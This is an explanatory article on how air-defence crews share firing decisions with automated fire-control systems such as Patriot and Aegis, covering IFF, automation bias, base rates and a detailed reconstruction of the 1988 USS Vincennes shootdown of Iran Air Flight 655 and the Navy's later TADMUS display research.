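# Why Air-Defence Crews Trust or Override Automated Fire-Control Systems, and How It Goes Wrong

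## How an air-defence crew and its computer share a decision to fire

Air defence means finding aircraft and missiles that may be about to attack and, if necessary, shooting them down. Two well-known American systems are Patriot, the Army's truck-mounted missile system, and Aegis, the radar-and-missile system on many Navy warships. Each is built around a fire-control system, made up of the radars, computers and consoles that track a target and guide a weapon to it. The computers detect, label and rank objects in the sky faster than people can. A small crew watches the displays in a shelter on the back of a truck or in a warship's combat information centre, the room from which the crew directs the ship in combat. They have minutes or seconds to accept or reject what the screen shows.

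Some crews have shot down airliners or their own side's jets, and others have failed to stop a real attack. Attacking one's own side by mistake is called friendly fire, or "fratricide" in much military writing. It caused 35 of the 148 American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for the US Congress. None of those deaths came from a ground-based air-defence missile, but the study's findings on how friendly fire happens apply to air defence too. A friendly-fire attack is usually the last in a series of mistakes, and correct information at any earlier point could have prevented it. Poor navigation, communication or planning is to blame at least as often as misidentification.

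### From first echo to launch

Suppose a radar picks up an unidentified aircraft 60 kilometres out, flying towards a defended port. The U.S. Army's field manual on air and missile defence (2020) divides what follows into six steps: surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess.

The machine does most of the surveillance and detection. The radar sweeps the sky, and when successive echoes fit a single moving object, the computer opens a track, a running record of that object's position, speed, height and label. The crew and computers refer to each track by a number. People shape this step beforehand by choosing which sector the radar covers and which automatic rules are switched on. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes one such rule on Aegis, which the crew can activate to delete tracks from the display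 if they look like weather clutter or other false returns. This keeps the screen readable, but an object that wrongly meets the criteria disappears before anyone has judged it.

Errors can also enter during tracking, when the computer has to attach each new echo to the right existing track. The radar may merge two aircraft flying close together into one echo, and it loses an aircraft that passes behind a mountain. One of the best clues to an aircraft's identity is having seen it take off from an enemy airfield, but the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that once its echo has merged with another and separated again, the radar cannot tell which aircraft came from there. The computer can then put one aircraft's label on the other.

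The division of work between crew and computer is most visible in identification. Both Patriot and Aegis have a manual mode, in which a person studies the track's location, speed, radio replies and electronic emissions and labels it friend, unknown or hostile. In automatic mode, the computer assigns the label by applying preset rules to much the same evidence, and the crew's only remaining job is to notice when the label is wrong. The Army manual separates two narrower tasks within identification. Classification establishes the object's type, model, nationality and other distinguishing features, while discrimination separates real objects from decoys and military objects from non-military ones.

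The next step is threat evaluation. The computer projects the track forward, estimates what the object is heading for and when it will arrive, and places it in a queue with the others. It also proposes a launcher or missile. The crew can change the order, but the queue depends on how each object is labelled, so a friendly aircraft labelled hostile will be near the top if it is flying towards something valuable.

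Authority to fire runs down a line of commanders that the Army calls the kill chain. The manual calls for delegating that authority to the lowest level possible, because every call to a higher headquarters takes time. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* favours somewhat more central control. It says that where identification is difficult, the lowest level with authority to fire on enemy aircraft and missiles may be a regional radar and control centre, some way above the battery. The battery is closest to its own radar picture, but the control centre also has information from other units.

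After the order to fire, the computer launches and guides the missile while the crew watches for the result. The crew can assess the first shot before firing again if they use "shoot-look-shoot", but not if they fire a salvo, in which two missiles launch almost together. Either way, the first missile may well destroy the aircraft, so a correction after launch is of little use.

### What the evidence can prove

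The most important clue is IFF, short for identification friend or foe. An interrogator, whose antenna points the same way as the radar beam, transmits a coded query, and a transponder aboard the aircraft transmits a coded reply. The equipment matches the reply to a track by the direction it came from. The long-serving Mark XII system sends queries at 1,030 megahertz and replies at 1,090. A query is a pair of pulses, spaced 8 microseconds apart to request an identity code or 21 to request altitude. The reply has twelve slots, each with or without a pulse, which gives 2¹², or 4,096, possible codes.

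Airliners use those same two modes for air traffic control, so a reply in either mode shows that an aircraft has a working transponder but little about whose it is. Proving that an aircraft is friendly requires an encrypted mode. In Mode 4, the interrogating signal carries up to 32 encrypted pulses, and a friendly transponder replies only if it recognises them as valid. Mode 4 was still the primary means of identifying friendly platforms in 2002, according to the Air Land Sea Application Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)*, a manual shared by the four American services. Its intended successor is Mode 5, a military-only mode with newer encryption. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, describes Mode 5 in *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5* as a remedy for known shortcomings of Mode 4.

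A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, though an enemy might record a genuine reply and play it back, which is one reason to change the codes often. The absence of a reply does not prove that an aircraft is hostile. Enemy bombers won't reply, but neither will airliners, which have no military codes. A friendly jet will also fail to reply if its transponder is broken or loaded with the wrong code, if jamming drowns the signal, or if so many radars are interrogating at once that the transponder cannot keep up. Pilots also told the Office of Technology Assessment that over Vietnam they had deliberately switched off their IFF on entering enemy airspace, for fear that a query would make it transmit and give them away.

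A US Navy radar reference from the Second World War, *IFF*, already classed an echo without a reply as "unidentified" and generally required further evidence before anyone could call it "enemy". The crew therefore has to look for other clues, each of which can mislead in its own way.

A track's flight profile is its speed, height and course, and whether it is climbing or descending. It can show that an object moves like a sea-skimming missile or like an airliner at cruise. But an attacker can imitate an airliner, and a harmless aircraft can turn towards a ship for unrelated reasons. Recent experience can also affect how crews interpret what they see. In training exercises, gunners who had just come under simulated attack were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile. Crews may also apply what the Office of Technology Assessment calls "guilt by association", treating every aircraft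 in a formation as hostile once one of them has been identified as such. This usually works, but it fails when the second aircraft is a friendly one chasing the first.

Air corridors are routes that commanders set aside for friendly aircraft through airspace otherwise left to missiles. An aircraft's presence in a corridor suggests that it is friendly. But an enemy who watches the traffic will soon find the corridors, so commanders have to move them frequently, and each move creates a new risk that friendly pilots will fly outside them. In the Gulf War, friendly aircraft strayed into the Army's air-defence areas many times. Patriot crews shot none of them down because they had standing orders not to fire at any aircraft.

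Radar and radio emissions can supply positive evidence of an enemy, which IFF cannot. Each type of radar transmits at characteristic frequencies and pulse rates. A ground radar can also detect the slight frequency shifts that spinning engine blades add to its echo. However, these signatures identify only the equipment, which can be sold to both sides. In 1991 Iraq flew French-made aircraft of the same types as France, which was fighting against it. Engine signatures are even weaker evidence, since the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport use the same engine.

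Crews also see what other radars have found through data links such as Link 16, the radio networks over which units share tracks and their own positions. Air Force doctrine calls for each track to be detected, labelled and passed on as fast as possible. That speed can also spread one unit's mistaken label to every screen, where it looks like a second opinion. In a large battle, the network can clog. In 1993, Patriot batteries could not establish on their own that an aircraft was hostile, so they relied on higher headquarters, over links that heavy traffic could saturate.

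Finally, the crew can radio the pilot with an instruction to identify the aircraft or turn away. The pilot has to be listening on that frequency, understand the message and realise that it isn't meant for another aircraft nearby. An enemy pilot can lie in reply, and if nobody replies, the crew still doesn't know whether the aircraft is hostile, just as with an unanswered IFF query.

### When the evidence runs out

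Because every clue is open to doubt, the rules of engagement, the orders that set when a crew may or must fire, also set in advance what the crew must assume about a track that stays unknown. The Office of Technology Assessment contrasts two cases. An aircraft carrier is a single, extremely valuable target that one attacker getting through could disable, so in wartime its defenders treat an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it can show that it is friendly or at least no threat. When several layers of defence cover a wide area, an intruder that gets past one layer will meet another, so the defenders hold fire until they have positive evidence that it is an enemy.

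Danger pushes crews towards the first rule whatever their orders. Orloff's *Analysis of Fratricide in United States Naval Surface and Submarine Forces* (1999) recounts that by the Second World War many captains told their gunners to fire on any aircraft that came within range, because aircraft were so fast that waiting to identify one could be disastrous. A 1991 Navy training document quoted by Kahn and colleagues warns that IFF equipment may be faulty and advises getting other aircraft to look at a silent contact, but says that the crew must assume the contact is an enemy if time is short. That rule is about which risk to take, but a crew under pressure may easily come to mistake silence for evidence of an enemy.

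### Consent, exception and the clock

How long the crew has to decide depends partly on whether a person or the computer starts the launch. Under control by consent, the system fires only if a person approves. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, for example, the computer identifies and ranks the threats, but an operator has to order each engagement. Under control by exception, the system fires at any track that meets preset conditions unless a person stops it. Patriot and Aegis both have such a mode.

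Suppose the unknown aircraft is detected 60 kilometres out, closing at 300 metres per second, a little over 1,000 kilometres an hour. The commander wants it stopped no nearer than 15 kilometres. The Army calls this the keep-out range, the distance at which a successful interception still spares the defended place. The aircraft covers the 45 kilometres in between in 150 seconds. An interceptor averaging 1,000 metres per second needs 15 seconds to reach the 15-kilometre line, so the crew must launch within 135 seconds of detection. If forming a track and sending the IFF queries takes 15 seconds, the crew has two minutes to read the display, try the radio, consult a higher headquarters and approve or refuse the launch. Leaving time for a second shot, with 10 seconds to see whether the first one hit, cuts that to just under a minute and a half.

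Under control by exception, the crew's deadline for stopping a launch depends on how quickly the computer acts rather than on the aircraft's distance. Suppose the computer labels the track hostile at the 15-second mark and needs 10 more seconds to assign a missile and launch. The crew has only those 10 seconds to catch a mistake, even though the aircraft is still more than 52 kilometres away and the launch could have waited nearly two minutes longer.

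The case for accepting this is speed. For an incoming missile at 1,500 metres per second, the same sum puts the last useful launch 15 seconds after detection, when the system has only just finished labelling it, so nobody has time to consent. If a distracted or undecided crew does nothing, the system fires under exception but not under consent, where the likely disaster is an attack that gets through.

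### How far to trust the label

Automation bias is the habit of giving an automated output more weight than the evidence warrants. Kahn and colleagues divide it into two kinds of error, both of which researchers have measured in the laboratory. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, for instance by approving fire on a friendly jet because the screen shows it as a missile. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the automation raised no alarm, even though other signs of the threat were visible.

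Automation bias is a form of over-reliance, which means trusting automation where it is wrong. Under-reliance means ignoring automation or switching it off where it is right. A crew that has had many false alarms, for example, may dismiss a real one. A crew needs calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Kahn and colleagues attribute how much people rely on a system to three factors: the user's own experience and confidence, the design of the system, and the training and rules of the organisation around it. Stress and lack of time can shift all of these.

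Calibration is hard partly because a machine's accuracy and the reliability of its alarms are different quantities. Take an invented example. Over some period a crew's radar follows 2,000 friendly tracks and 2 enemy missiles. An automated aid catches 98% of missiles and wrongly labels only 1 friendly track in 1,000 as a missile. On average the results come out like this:

| | Labelled "missile" | Not labelled "missile" | Total |
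|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy missiles | 1.96 | 0.04 | 2 |
| Friendly tracks | 2 | 1,998 | 2,000 |
| All tracks | 3.96 | 1,998.04 | 2,002 |

The aid labels about 99.9% of all tracks correctly, but only 1.96 of its 3.96 "missile" labels, or 49.5%, belong to missiles. The cause is the base rate, the proportion of missiles among everything in the sky. Friendly aircraft are so numerous that a tiny error rate among them produces as many alarms as the real missiles do. If 200 missiles came in among the same 2,000 friendly aircraft, the aid would produce 196 correct "missile" labels and 2 wrong ones, so 99% of its alarms would be true. A crew that learned to trust the aid during a heavy bombardment would trust it far too much on a quiet night when its own side's jets were coming home.

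A second check can help a great deal if its errors are unrelated to the aid's. Suppose that nine friends in ten answer IFF and no missile does. If mislabelled friends are as likely to answer as any others, only about 0.2 of the 2 mislabelled friends will be silent, and a "missile" label with no IFF reply is right about 91% of the time. But if the aid used the missing reply to choose its label, the friends it mislabels will tend to be the silent ones. If all of them are silent, checking the IFF display again leaves the odds at about even, however much it feels like confirmation. The Office of Technology Assessment similarly noted that an identification device that is 90% reliable is good enough as a last check on top of existing procedures, but would be disastrous as a replacement for them.

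## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988: correct data, wrong report

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis radar and computers tracked the airliner accurately from take-off to impact, and recorded it climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code. But the crew told the captain that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter and, shortly before he fired, that it was descending towards the ship.

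Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, reconstructed the engagement from the ship's data tapes, which logged the position, height and radio replies of every track and many of the buttons that operators pressed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team could not recover what was on the displays of the captain and his two senior assistants. According to Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, there was also no recording of the crew's internal voice circuit. The airliner's path is therefore known to the second, but accounts of who said what, and when, rely largely on memory.

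### Seven minutes

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, and both were attacking ships in the Gulf. After Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987, the US revised its rules of engagement to make clear that American captains did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airport that its air force shared with airlines, and there had been intelligence warnings of an attack over the 4 July weekend.

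Vincennes and another American ship, USS Elmer Montgomery, were already firing at Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, left Bandar Abbas 27 minutes late. The table follows Fogarty's timeline and gives distances in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres) and heights in feet, as the crew did.

| Time (GMT) | Distance from ship | Recorded height | What the crew did |
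|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | just after take-off | Labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 | Sent the first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | Reported a military IFF code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | Told headquarters that the ship would fire at 20 nautical miles |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | Held fire and pointed a fire-control radar at the aircraft |
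| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Began, soon afterwards, to report a descent |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 | Launched two missiles |
| 06:54 | 8 | 13,500 | Hit the airliner |

General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, reviewed the report and counted 7 minutes 5 seconds from detection to the decision to fire. Fogarty counted 7 minutes 8 seconds from detection to impact. The counts differ by only three seconds, but the airliner flew two nautical miles between launch and impact, which took about 19 seconds, so the counts must start at different moments. Captain Will Rogers knew of the aircraft as a possible threat for about four minutes, but Crist judged that he really had less than one minute to decide, as the aircraft came within ten nautical miles.

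The crew took the airliner's silence on the radio as strong evidence that it was hostile. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the US Navy's history command, lists seven warnings on the military distress frequency and three on the civilian one. The ship sent none on the air-traffic-control frequencies. Fogarty thought that the pilot, busy with the climb and with two control centres, was probably not monitoring the civilian distress frequency. Even if he was, he had little reason to think the warnings were meant for him, because they described an aircraft by course and speed without mentioning its transponder code, and one was addressed to an "Iranian F-14".

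The crew also checked the airline timetable when the track first appeared and found no match. Cox attributes the missed match to poor light in the combat information centre, the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's late departure.

### A military code from somewhere else

The F-14 label began with one IFF reading. Throughout the flight, the airliner's transponder replied with the code 6760 in Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use. At about 06:50, however, the ship's identification supervisor reported a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with the code 1100, which American intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. Airbus had never delivered an airliner that could transmit in Mode II.

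Fogarty's explanation depends on the range gate, the window of distance from which the supervisor's separate IFF readout accepted replies. When the supervisor selected the aircraft as it left Bandar Abbas, the gate was set over the airport. The marker on his display then followed the aircraft, but the gate stayed over the airport unless someone moved it by hand. He left the aircraft selected for almost 90 seconds, during which it flew several nautical miles towards the ship. Any reply he received from the airport during that time would appear on the readout as though it came from the aircraft.

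A military aircraft on the ground at the airport could have answered the ship's query. Its reply would normally have had trouble reaching a ship so far away, but that morning layers of air near the sea's surface were bending radio waves back down and carrying them well beyond their usual range, an effect called ducting. Fogarty named an F-14, an F-4 fighter and a C-130 transport as candidates, and nobody has established which it was. Time noted that a C-130's signal differs from an F-14's, which makes the transport less likely if the supervisor read the code correctly.

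The crew had a way to catch the mistake. The ship's main computer, which attached each IFF reply to a particular track, never attached a Mode II reply to this one. Another operator, the tactical information coordinator, queried the aircraft again after hearing the report and got only Mode III. That was evidence that the aircraft was not an F-14, since one that had answered in Mode II would probably do so again. But the crew knew that Iranian military aircraft sometimes answered in Mode III and flew along civilian routes, so to them the evidence was weak.

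Another crew member then attached the label "F-14" to the track on the large screens. The captain and his senior officers could see the label, but nothing on the screens showed that it was inferred from a single reading.

Recent experience made the label easy to believe. Over the previous month, American ships in the region had challenged 150 contacts by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. Yet at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one regional control centre in one week that July. The ships challenged only contacts that already looked suspicious, so their challenges were a poor guide to how many airliners were in the sky.

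At about 06:51 one officer saw the aircraft rising slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet, jumped up and told Rogers that it was a "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard, but the crew went on treating it as an F-14.

### Height on the small readouts only

Aegis displayed the tactical picture on four screens, each 42 inches square, in front of the captain and his senior officers. A symbol marked each track, a line showed its course and speed, and operators could add a label of up to 24 characters. The screens could not show altitude in real time. The radar operators could not tell an aircraft's size, so an airliner and a fighter looked alike. One screen showed the civilian air corridor as a single line, although the corridor was 20 nautical miles wide. The airliner was inside the corridor, 3.37 nautical miles from the centre. Rogers considered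 its distance from the line suspicious because earlier airliners had flown along the middle.

To find an aircraft's altitude, an operator had to select its track and read a number from the character readout, a small panel on the console. Fogarty's list of what the panel showed includes altitude but not whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so an operator had to compare readings over time to find out.

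At least some of the crew were reading the airliner's altitude correctly. The ship's radio warnings gave it as 4,000 feet at 06:49, 7,000 feet at 06:51, and 9,000 and then 10,000 feet at 06:52. The last of these warnings went out about a minute and a half before the missile launch. A written log of them would have shown that the airliner was climbing.

The range and altitude that Rogers heard were also correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, when the tactical information coordinator began to report, wrongly, that it was losing height. He feared that the gunboats had distracted the officers from the approaching aircraft, so he called out updates whenever he found a gap on the shared voice circuit, and towards the end he was shouting.

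The air-warfare adviser sitting beside Captain Rogers accepted the report and told him as a fact that the aircraft was descending. He told investigators, "I had no reason to doubt them." He had a character readout directly in front of him, and Crist wrote that a quick look at it would have shown the altitude increasing.

Rogers had organised the room in a way that made this failure more likely. For operations in the Gulf, he had moved the main job of coordinating air defence from its usual console to the adviser, in whom he had great confidence. An inexperienced officer took over the usual console and, by Fogarty's account, acted largely as an operator. The adviser also had to describe the air and surface situations to headquarters by radio. Crist considered the change tactically sound but concluded that it had removed a second check on information from the air-defence consoles.

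Rogers did not make the check either. His display was set to the gunboats, and he normally left the character readout to operators he considered better trained to read it. The voice circuit was also so busy that its quality fell, and the crew had to switch between two channels. A false report could reach everyone on the circuit at once, but to correct it someone had to stop, look at a number and find a gap to speak.

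Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF gate follow the selected aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested displaying the words "ascending" or "descending" as well. The Navy later funded research on better displays for such decisions.

### Where the descent came from

Fogarty could not reconcile the testimony with the tapes, so he asked for help from a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who reached Bahrain after the hearings had closed. They attributed the discrepancy to "scenario fulfilment", in which someone who is already sure what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. The coordinator was certain that an F-14 was ignoring warnings and heading for his ship. The medical team suggested that he had imagined a descent because it would fit an attack. The coordinator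 also thought that the officer at the air-warfare console was weak, which may have encouraged him to take the lead.

Scenario fulfilment explains the direction of the error but does not easily explain its timing. Members of the crew had believed the aircraft was an F-14 since about 06:50, yet the altitude reports to the captain stayed correct for roughly another three minutes. If belief alone distorted the readings, the errors would probably have started sooner.

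Fogarty also offered a more ordinary possibility. In the excitement, the coordinator may have called out only ranges, which others took for altitudes, or he may have confused the two figures on his readout. The figures fit this explanation well. As the aircraft approached, its range fell through 11, 10 and 9 nautical miles. Someone who took those figures for thousands of feet would conclude that it was losing 1,000 feet with every mile, which is the rate of descent that Crist found in the reports. The coordinator remembered an altitude of 10,000 feet at a range of 10 nautical miles, where the recorded altitude was 12,950 feet. Scenario fulfilment may still have played a part, since a crew expecting an attack would be less likely to question a falling number.

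Other memories of low altitude were probably of the aircraft after the missiles hit it. Several operators remembered 7,800 feet, and the ship's report that day gave the same figure. The tapes show that the aircraft was at 7,800 feet as it fell into the sea, 33 seconds after impact.

Rogers later gave a different explanation, that an operator had read him the altitude of another aircraft. Vincennes had first numbered the airliner's track 4474. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, reported the same aircraft over the data link as 4131. The Aegis computers matched both numbers to one aircraft and kept 4131, without alerting anyone to the change. According to Rogers, a destroyer outside the Gulf then gave the freed number, 4474, to an American A-6 attack jet, and a British warship brought that track onto the shared link.

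Rogers told Dotterway in interviews that when the airliner was 20 nautical miles away, he asked what track 4474 was doing. He believed that an operator typed in the old number instead of selecting the symbol on the screen. The operator would then have seen the A-6, which was descending at about 459 knots (roughly 850 kilometres an hour).

The tapes confirm part of this account. During 06:52 an operator selected track 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots, so the old number certainly belonged to another aircraft by then. Fogarty found no mix-up of numbers on the data link, but that finding concerned 4131 and does not rule out confusion over 4474. There is no such record of the question Rogers remembered asking or the answer he received.

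Dotterway tried to test his account statistically. She took 18 recollections by crew members and plotted the remembered altitudes against time. They showed only a loose downward trend, with a correlation of −0.49, where −1 would be a perfectly straight decline. She then removed the recollections that agreed with the tapes, which showed a climb, and two that fitted neither pattern. The correlation strengthened to −0.84, which she took as evidence that the crew had been watching two aircraft. But removing the memories of a climb was bound to leave a clearer descent, even if the remaining memories came from misread ranges or the falling wreck.

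Her evidence on speed is more persuasive. Two crew members remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots, close to the distant jet's 448, but the airliner never exceeded 385 in the readings recorded before impact. Confusing range with altitude would not produce the speeds they remembered.

The timing also casts doubt on the track-number explanation. In a critical account published five years after the shootdown, the U.S. Naval Institute objected that Rogers had announced his intention to fire before the aircraft reached 20 nautical miles, so the reappearance of 4474 at that point could not have prompted the decision. The objection only partly succeeds, because Rogers held fire at 20 nautical miles and made his final decision more than a minute later.

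The timing on the tapes makes it harder to attribute the reports of a descent to the old track number, 4474. That track had dropped out of the ship's system by 06:53:45, about 40 seconds after the operator selected it, and Crowe placed the first report of a descent shortly after that. Some crew members remembered talk of a descent earlier, when the airliner was 20 to 25 nautical miles away. If they were right, the old number could have contributed. It is less likely to have misled the coordinator, the main source of the later reports, because he remembered noticing the new track number when the aircraft was still more than 30 nautical miles away.

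Stress is part of most accounts, and the crew was under a lot of it. At 06:50 a shell jammed in the forward gun. The ship then turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other gun, throwing books and loose equipment to the floor of the combat information centre. The lights on the large screens flickered and the crew could hear the guns. Dotterway objected that the mistaken readings were too consistent for stress to be the main cause. That argument assumes the operators made their mistakes independently, but they were listening to the same voice circuit. Crowe noted that three others had supported the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending, and that it was unclear whether they had reached it separately. Stress and the gunfight better explain why nobody checked the report than why the aircraft was reported as descending.

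### Did the false descent decide the matter?

Crist and Crowe both thought Rogers had acted reasonably given what he knew, but they disagreed about how much the false report mattered. Crist wrote that the adviser's last statement, that the aircraft was descending rapidly towards the ship, "may have been pivotal". Crist issued the adviser a private letter of censure for failing to make sure his information was accurate.

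Crowe thought it unlikely that this one piece of information would have settled the issue. The aircraft had left an airfield that the Iranian military used, it was flying straight at the ship during a fight with Iranian boats, and it had not answered any warning. Without the F-14 label it would have remained "unidentified, assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe argued that even an aircraft at 13,000 feet could have descended to attack within the remaining nine nautical miles. He recommended cancelling the letter, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci withdrew it.

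Crowe and Crist also timed the report differently. Crowe put the first mention of a descent 20 to 30 seconds before the order to fire. Rogers already had his task force commander's permission by then, as Crowe said at the press briefing covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crist said the adviser told Rogers of an attack profile and a rapid descent during the final minute and 40 seconds. If Crist's timing is right, the false report had more time to influence Rogers.

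Rogers's behaviour partly supports Crist's view. When the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, Rogers had the F-14 label, permission to fire and an adviser who wanted to shoot, but he waited because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft. By the time he fired, the aircraft was closer, still silent and, as far as he knew, descending. An accurate report that it was climbing would have given him a reason to keep waiting.

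Rogers could not have waited long, because his own missiles would soon be unusable and he believed that Iranian F-14s might carry the Maverick, a missile with a range of up to 13 nautical miles. Cox says there was no intelligence that the F-14s had been modified to carry it, only an assessment that such a modification was possible. Fogarty took a middle position, concluding that Rogers "might not have engaged" had he relied only on the ship's computer data.

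### How the ship came to be in a gunfight

Crowe took the surface battle and the shortage of time as given, but critics of the ship's conduct argue that Rogers had helped create both. The U.S. Naval Institute account, which relies heavily on David Carlson, who commanded USS Sides, describes Rogers racing north at top speed for half an hour after Iranian boats fired near his helicopter. The pilot had flown within two or three miles of the boats, despite orders to stay at least four miles away. He later denied this in a published letter, contradicting his own sworn testimony.

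The two American ships crossed into Iranian territorial waters at about 06:40. Rogers received permission to fire at 06:41, having justified his request by saying that the boats were closing on his ships. But the boats did not turn towards him until 06:42, a time that Crowe disclosed to Congress only in 1992. The American ships opened fire at 06:43. The critics argue that going more slowly would have given Rogers more time to assess both the boats and the aircraft.

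The first official accounts left out Vincennes's crossing into Iranian waters. Reagan (1988), in *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives*, told Congress the day after the shootdown that the ships had been in international waters. The unclassified version of Fogarty's report did not mention the crossing either. Cox, writing for the Navy thirty years later, accepts that Vincennes was in Iranian waters in violation of standing orders and says Crowe eventually admitted it. Rogers continued to deny it after he retired.

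Fogarty held that Iran shared responsibility because it had let an airliner fly near a battle, and Crowe assigned Iran the principal blame. The U.S. Naval Institute account questions how the pilot or the controllers at Bandar Abbas could have known about the fighting. Iran accused the United States of shooting down the airliner deliberately, and Cox reports that Iranians still regard it as a deliberate war crime. The evidence from the ship points to a mistake, since the crew addressed the aircraft as an F-14 before firing and reported destroying one 25 minutes after the launch. Rogers was also criticized for how he had got into the fight, and this evidence does not address that criticism.

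### Trust in colleagues and trust in Aegis

The false report of a descent was close to the opposite of automation bias, although researchers and military writers often discuss the Vincennes alongside cases of it. The computer's altitude was right, but the adviser gave more weight to a colleague's voice. He told investigators that the data had meant nothing to him at that point because he was reacting to people he had worked with and knew to be reliable. This was not quite a case of distrusting the machine either, since nobody looked at the readout and rejected it.

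The Mode II reading is closer to automation bias, because the supervisor acted on an electronic readout without allowing for where its gate was pointing. But the ship's main computer showed only Mode III for the same track, so trusting automation could have led the crew to either answer. They settled on the reading that fitted the threat they had been warned about.

The clearest signs of too much faith in Aegis come from outside Vincennes. On USS Sides, Carlson had the same track through the data link and heard Vincennes call it an F-14. He saw that it was climbing and emitting no radar signals, and he knew of no precedent for an F-14 attacking a ship. He judged it no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. This was easier for him because the aircraft was due to pass over Vincennes, not Sides.

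Cox writes that Carlson had assessed the aircraft as an airliner. By Carlson's own account, he still thought it was an F-14, but a harmless one. Some of his operators had recognised the IFF code as that of a flight carrying pilgrims. One remembered that he and a colleague had reported this to the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. Carlson learned of their conclusion only after Vincennes had fired its missiles.

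When Rogers announced that he would fire, Carlson was astonished and went through the evidence again. He told the U.S. Naval Institute that he then thought, "He must know something I don't know," because Rogers had an Aegis cruiser and an intelligence team aboard. Carlson said nothing over the radio. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* reports that, in a published criticism, he regretted not having pushed for another look at the IFF.

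The task force commander in Bahrain, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, could not check the reports from Vincennes because his flagship had no usable real-time data link. Fogarty found that Less agreed to the engagement partly because he had confidence in Rogers and in the capability of Aegis. But as Crowe pointed out, Aegis could not tell what type of aircraft it was tracking, and a crew member had entered the "F-14" shown on the large screen.

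## Displays redesigned after the Vincennes and tested on naval officers

The US Navy responded to the shootdown with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Its researchers studied how a ship's captain and tactical action officer, who directs the fighting on the captain's behalf, identify a track and decide how to respond. They then built a new display for those two roles and tested it on experienced officers in a simulator.

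The programme's name reflects an early diagnosis by five psychologists, who told Congress that intense stress, made worse by complex technology, had led to predictable failures of judgement aboard the Vincennes. By 1996 the researchers were concentrating on how much the existing screens required officers to remember, which was easier to change.

### How experienced officers judge a track

Most earlier decision aids followed a textbook method of listing the options, scoring each on several weighted criteria and picking the highest total. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, argued that this takes too long when an aircraft is minutes away. They drew instead on studies of experienced people working in settings such as emergency rooms and fire services, and identified two strategies.

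The more common strategy is pattern matching, which the researchers called feature matching. An officer compares what a track is doing with remembered cases, and when one fits, the usual response comes to mind too. For example, a fast, low aircraft heading for the ship with its radar on matches a familiar pattern of attack. When facts conflict or are missing, the officer may instead build a story to explain the track's behaviour. If an aircraft ignores radio warnings while climbing along an air corridor, the officer might suppose that its pilot is listening to another frequency.

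Analysts had measured how often officers used each strategy by studying 14 real incidents from an Aegis combat information centre. They found 183 decisions, 103 of them judgements about what was going on. Officers reached about 87% of those judgements by matching. Hutchins and colleagues give 13% for story building, while *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996), which reports the main test of the new display, gives 12%. When choosing what to do, officers compared several options only about one time in twenty. These percentages are rough, because the sample was small and the analysts had to infer which strategy each officer had used. They still suggest that an officer who starts with the wrong pattern will seldom weigh it against another.

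Hutchins and colleagues also describe a baseline experiment on simulated versions of the existing consoles. Six teams, each made up of a captain and a tactical action officer, went through four scenarios of about 25 minutes. Each scenario had 11 to 14 aircraft or ships that needed attention, among many that did not. The researchers transcribed everything the teams said and counted the errors that could have cost lives or caused serious political embarrassment. The number of these errors averaged 14 and ranged from 9 to 22. The officers took only about half of the actions their rules of engagement required.

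Most of the errors were failures to act, such as doing nothing when an approaching aircraft had come within firing range. In two cases officers wrongly engaged an aircraft, both times a Mirage fighter. The researchers counted these as errors because one team had not identified the aircraft and the other had not warned it first, not necessarily because the Mirages should have been left alone.

Morrison and colleagues report that officers recalled track 7003 as 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and attributed one track's past behaviour to another. Some officers also kept their first assessment of a track throughout the scenario, whatever they learned later. Mistaking a climb for a descent was the central error on the Vincennes, and these officers made it in a laboratory, where no lives were at risk. An ordinary lapse of memory is therefore a more plausible part of the explanation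 for the Vincennes, although Morrison and colleagues do not say how often officers made this error.

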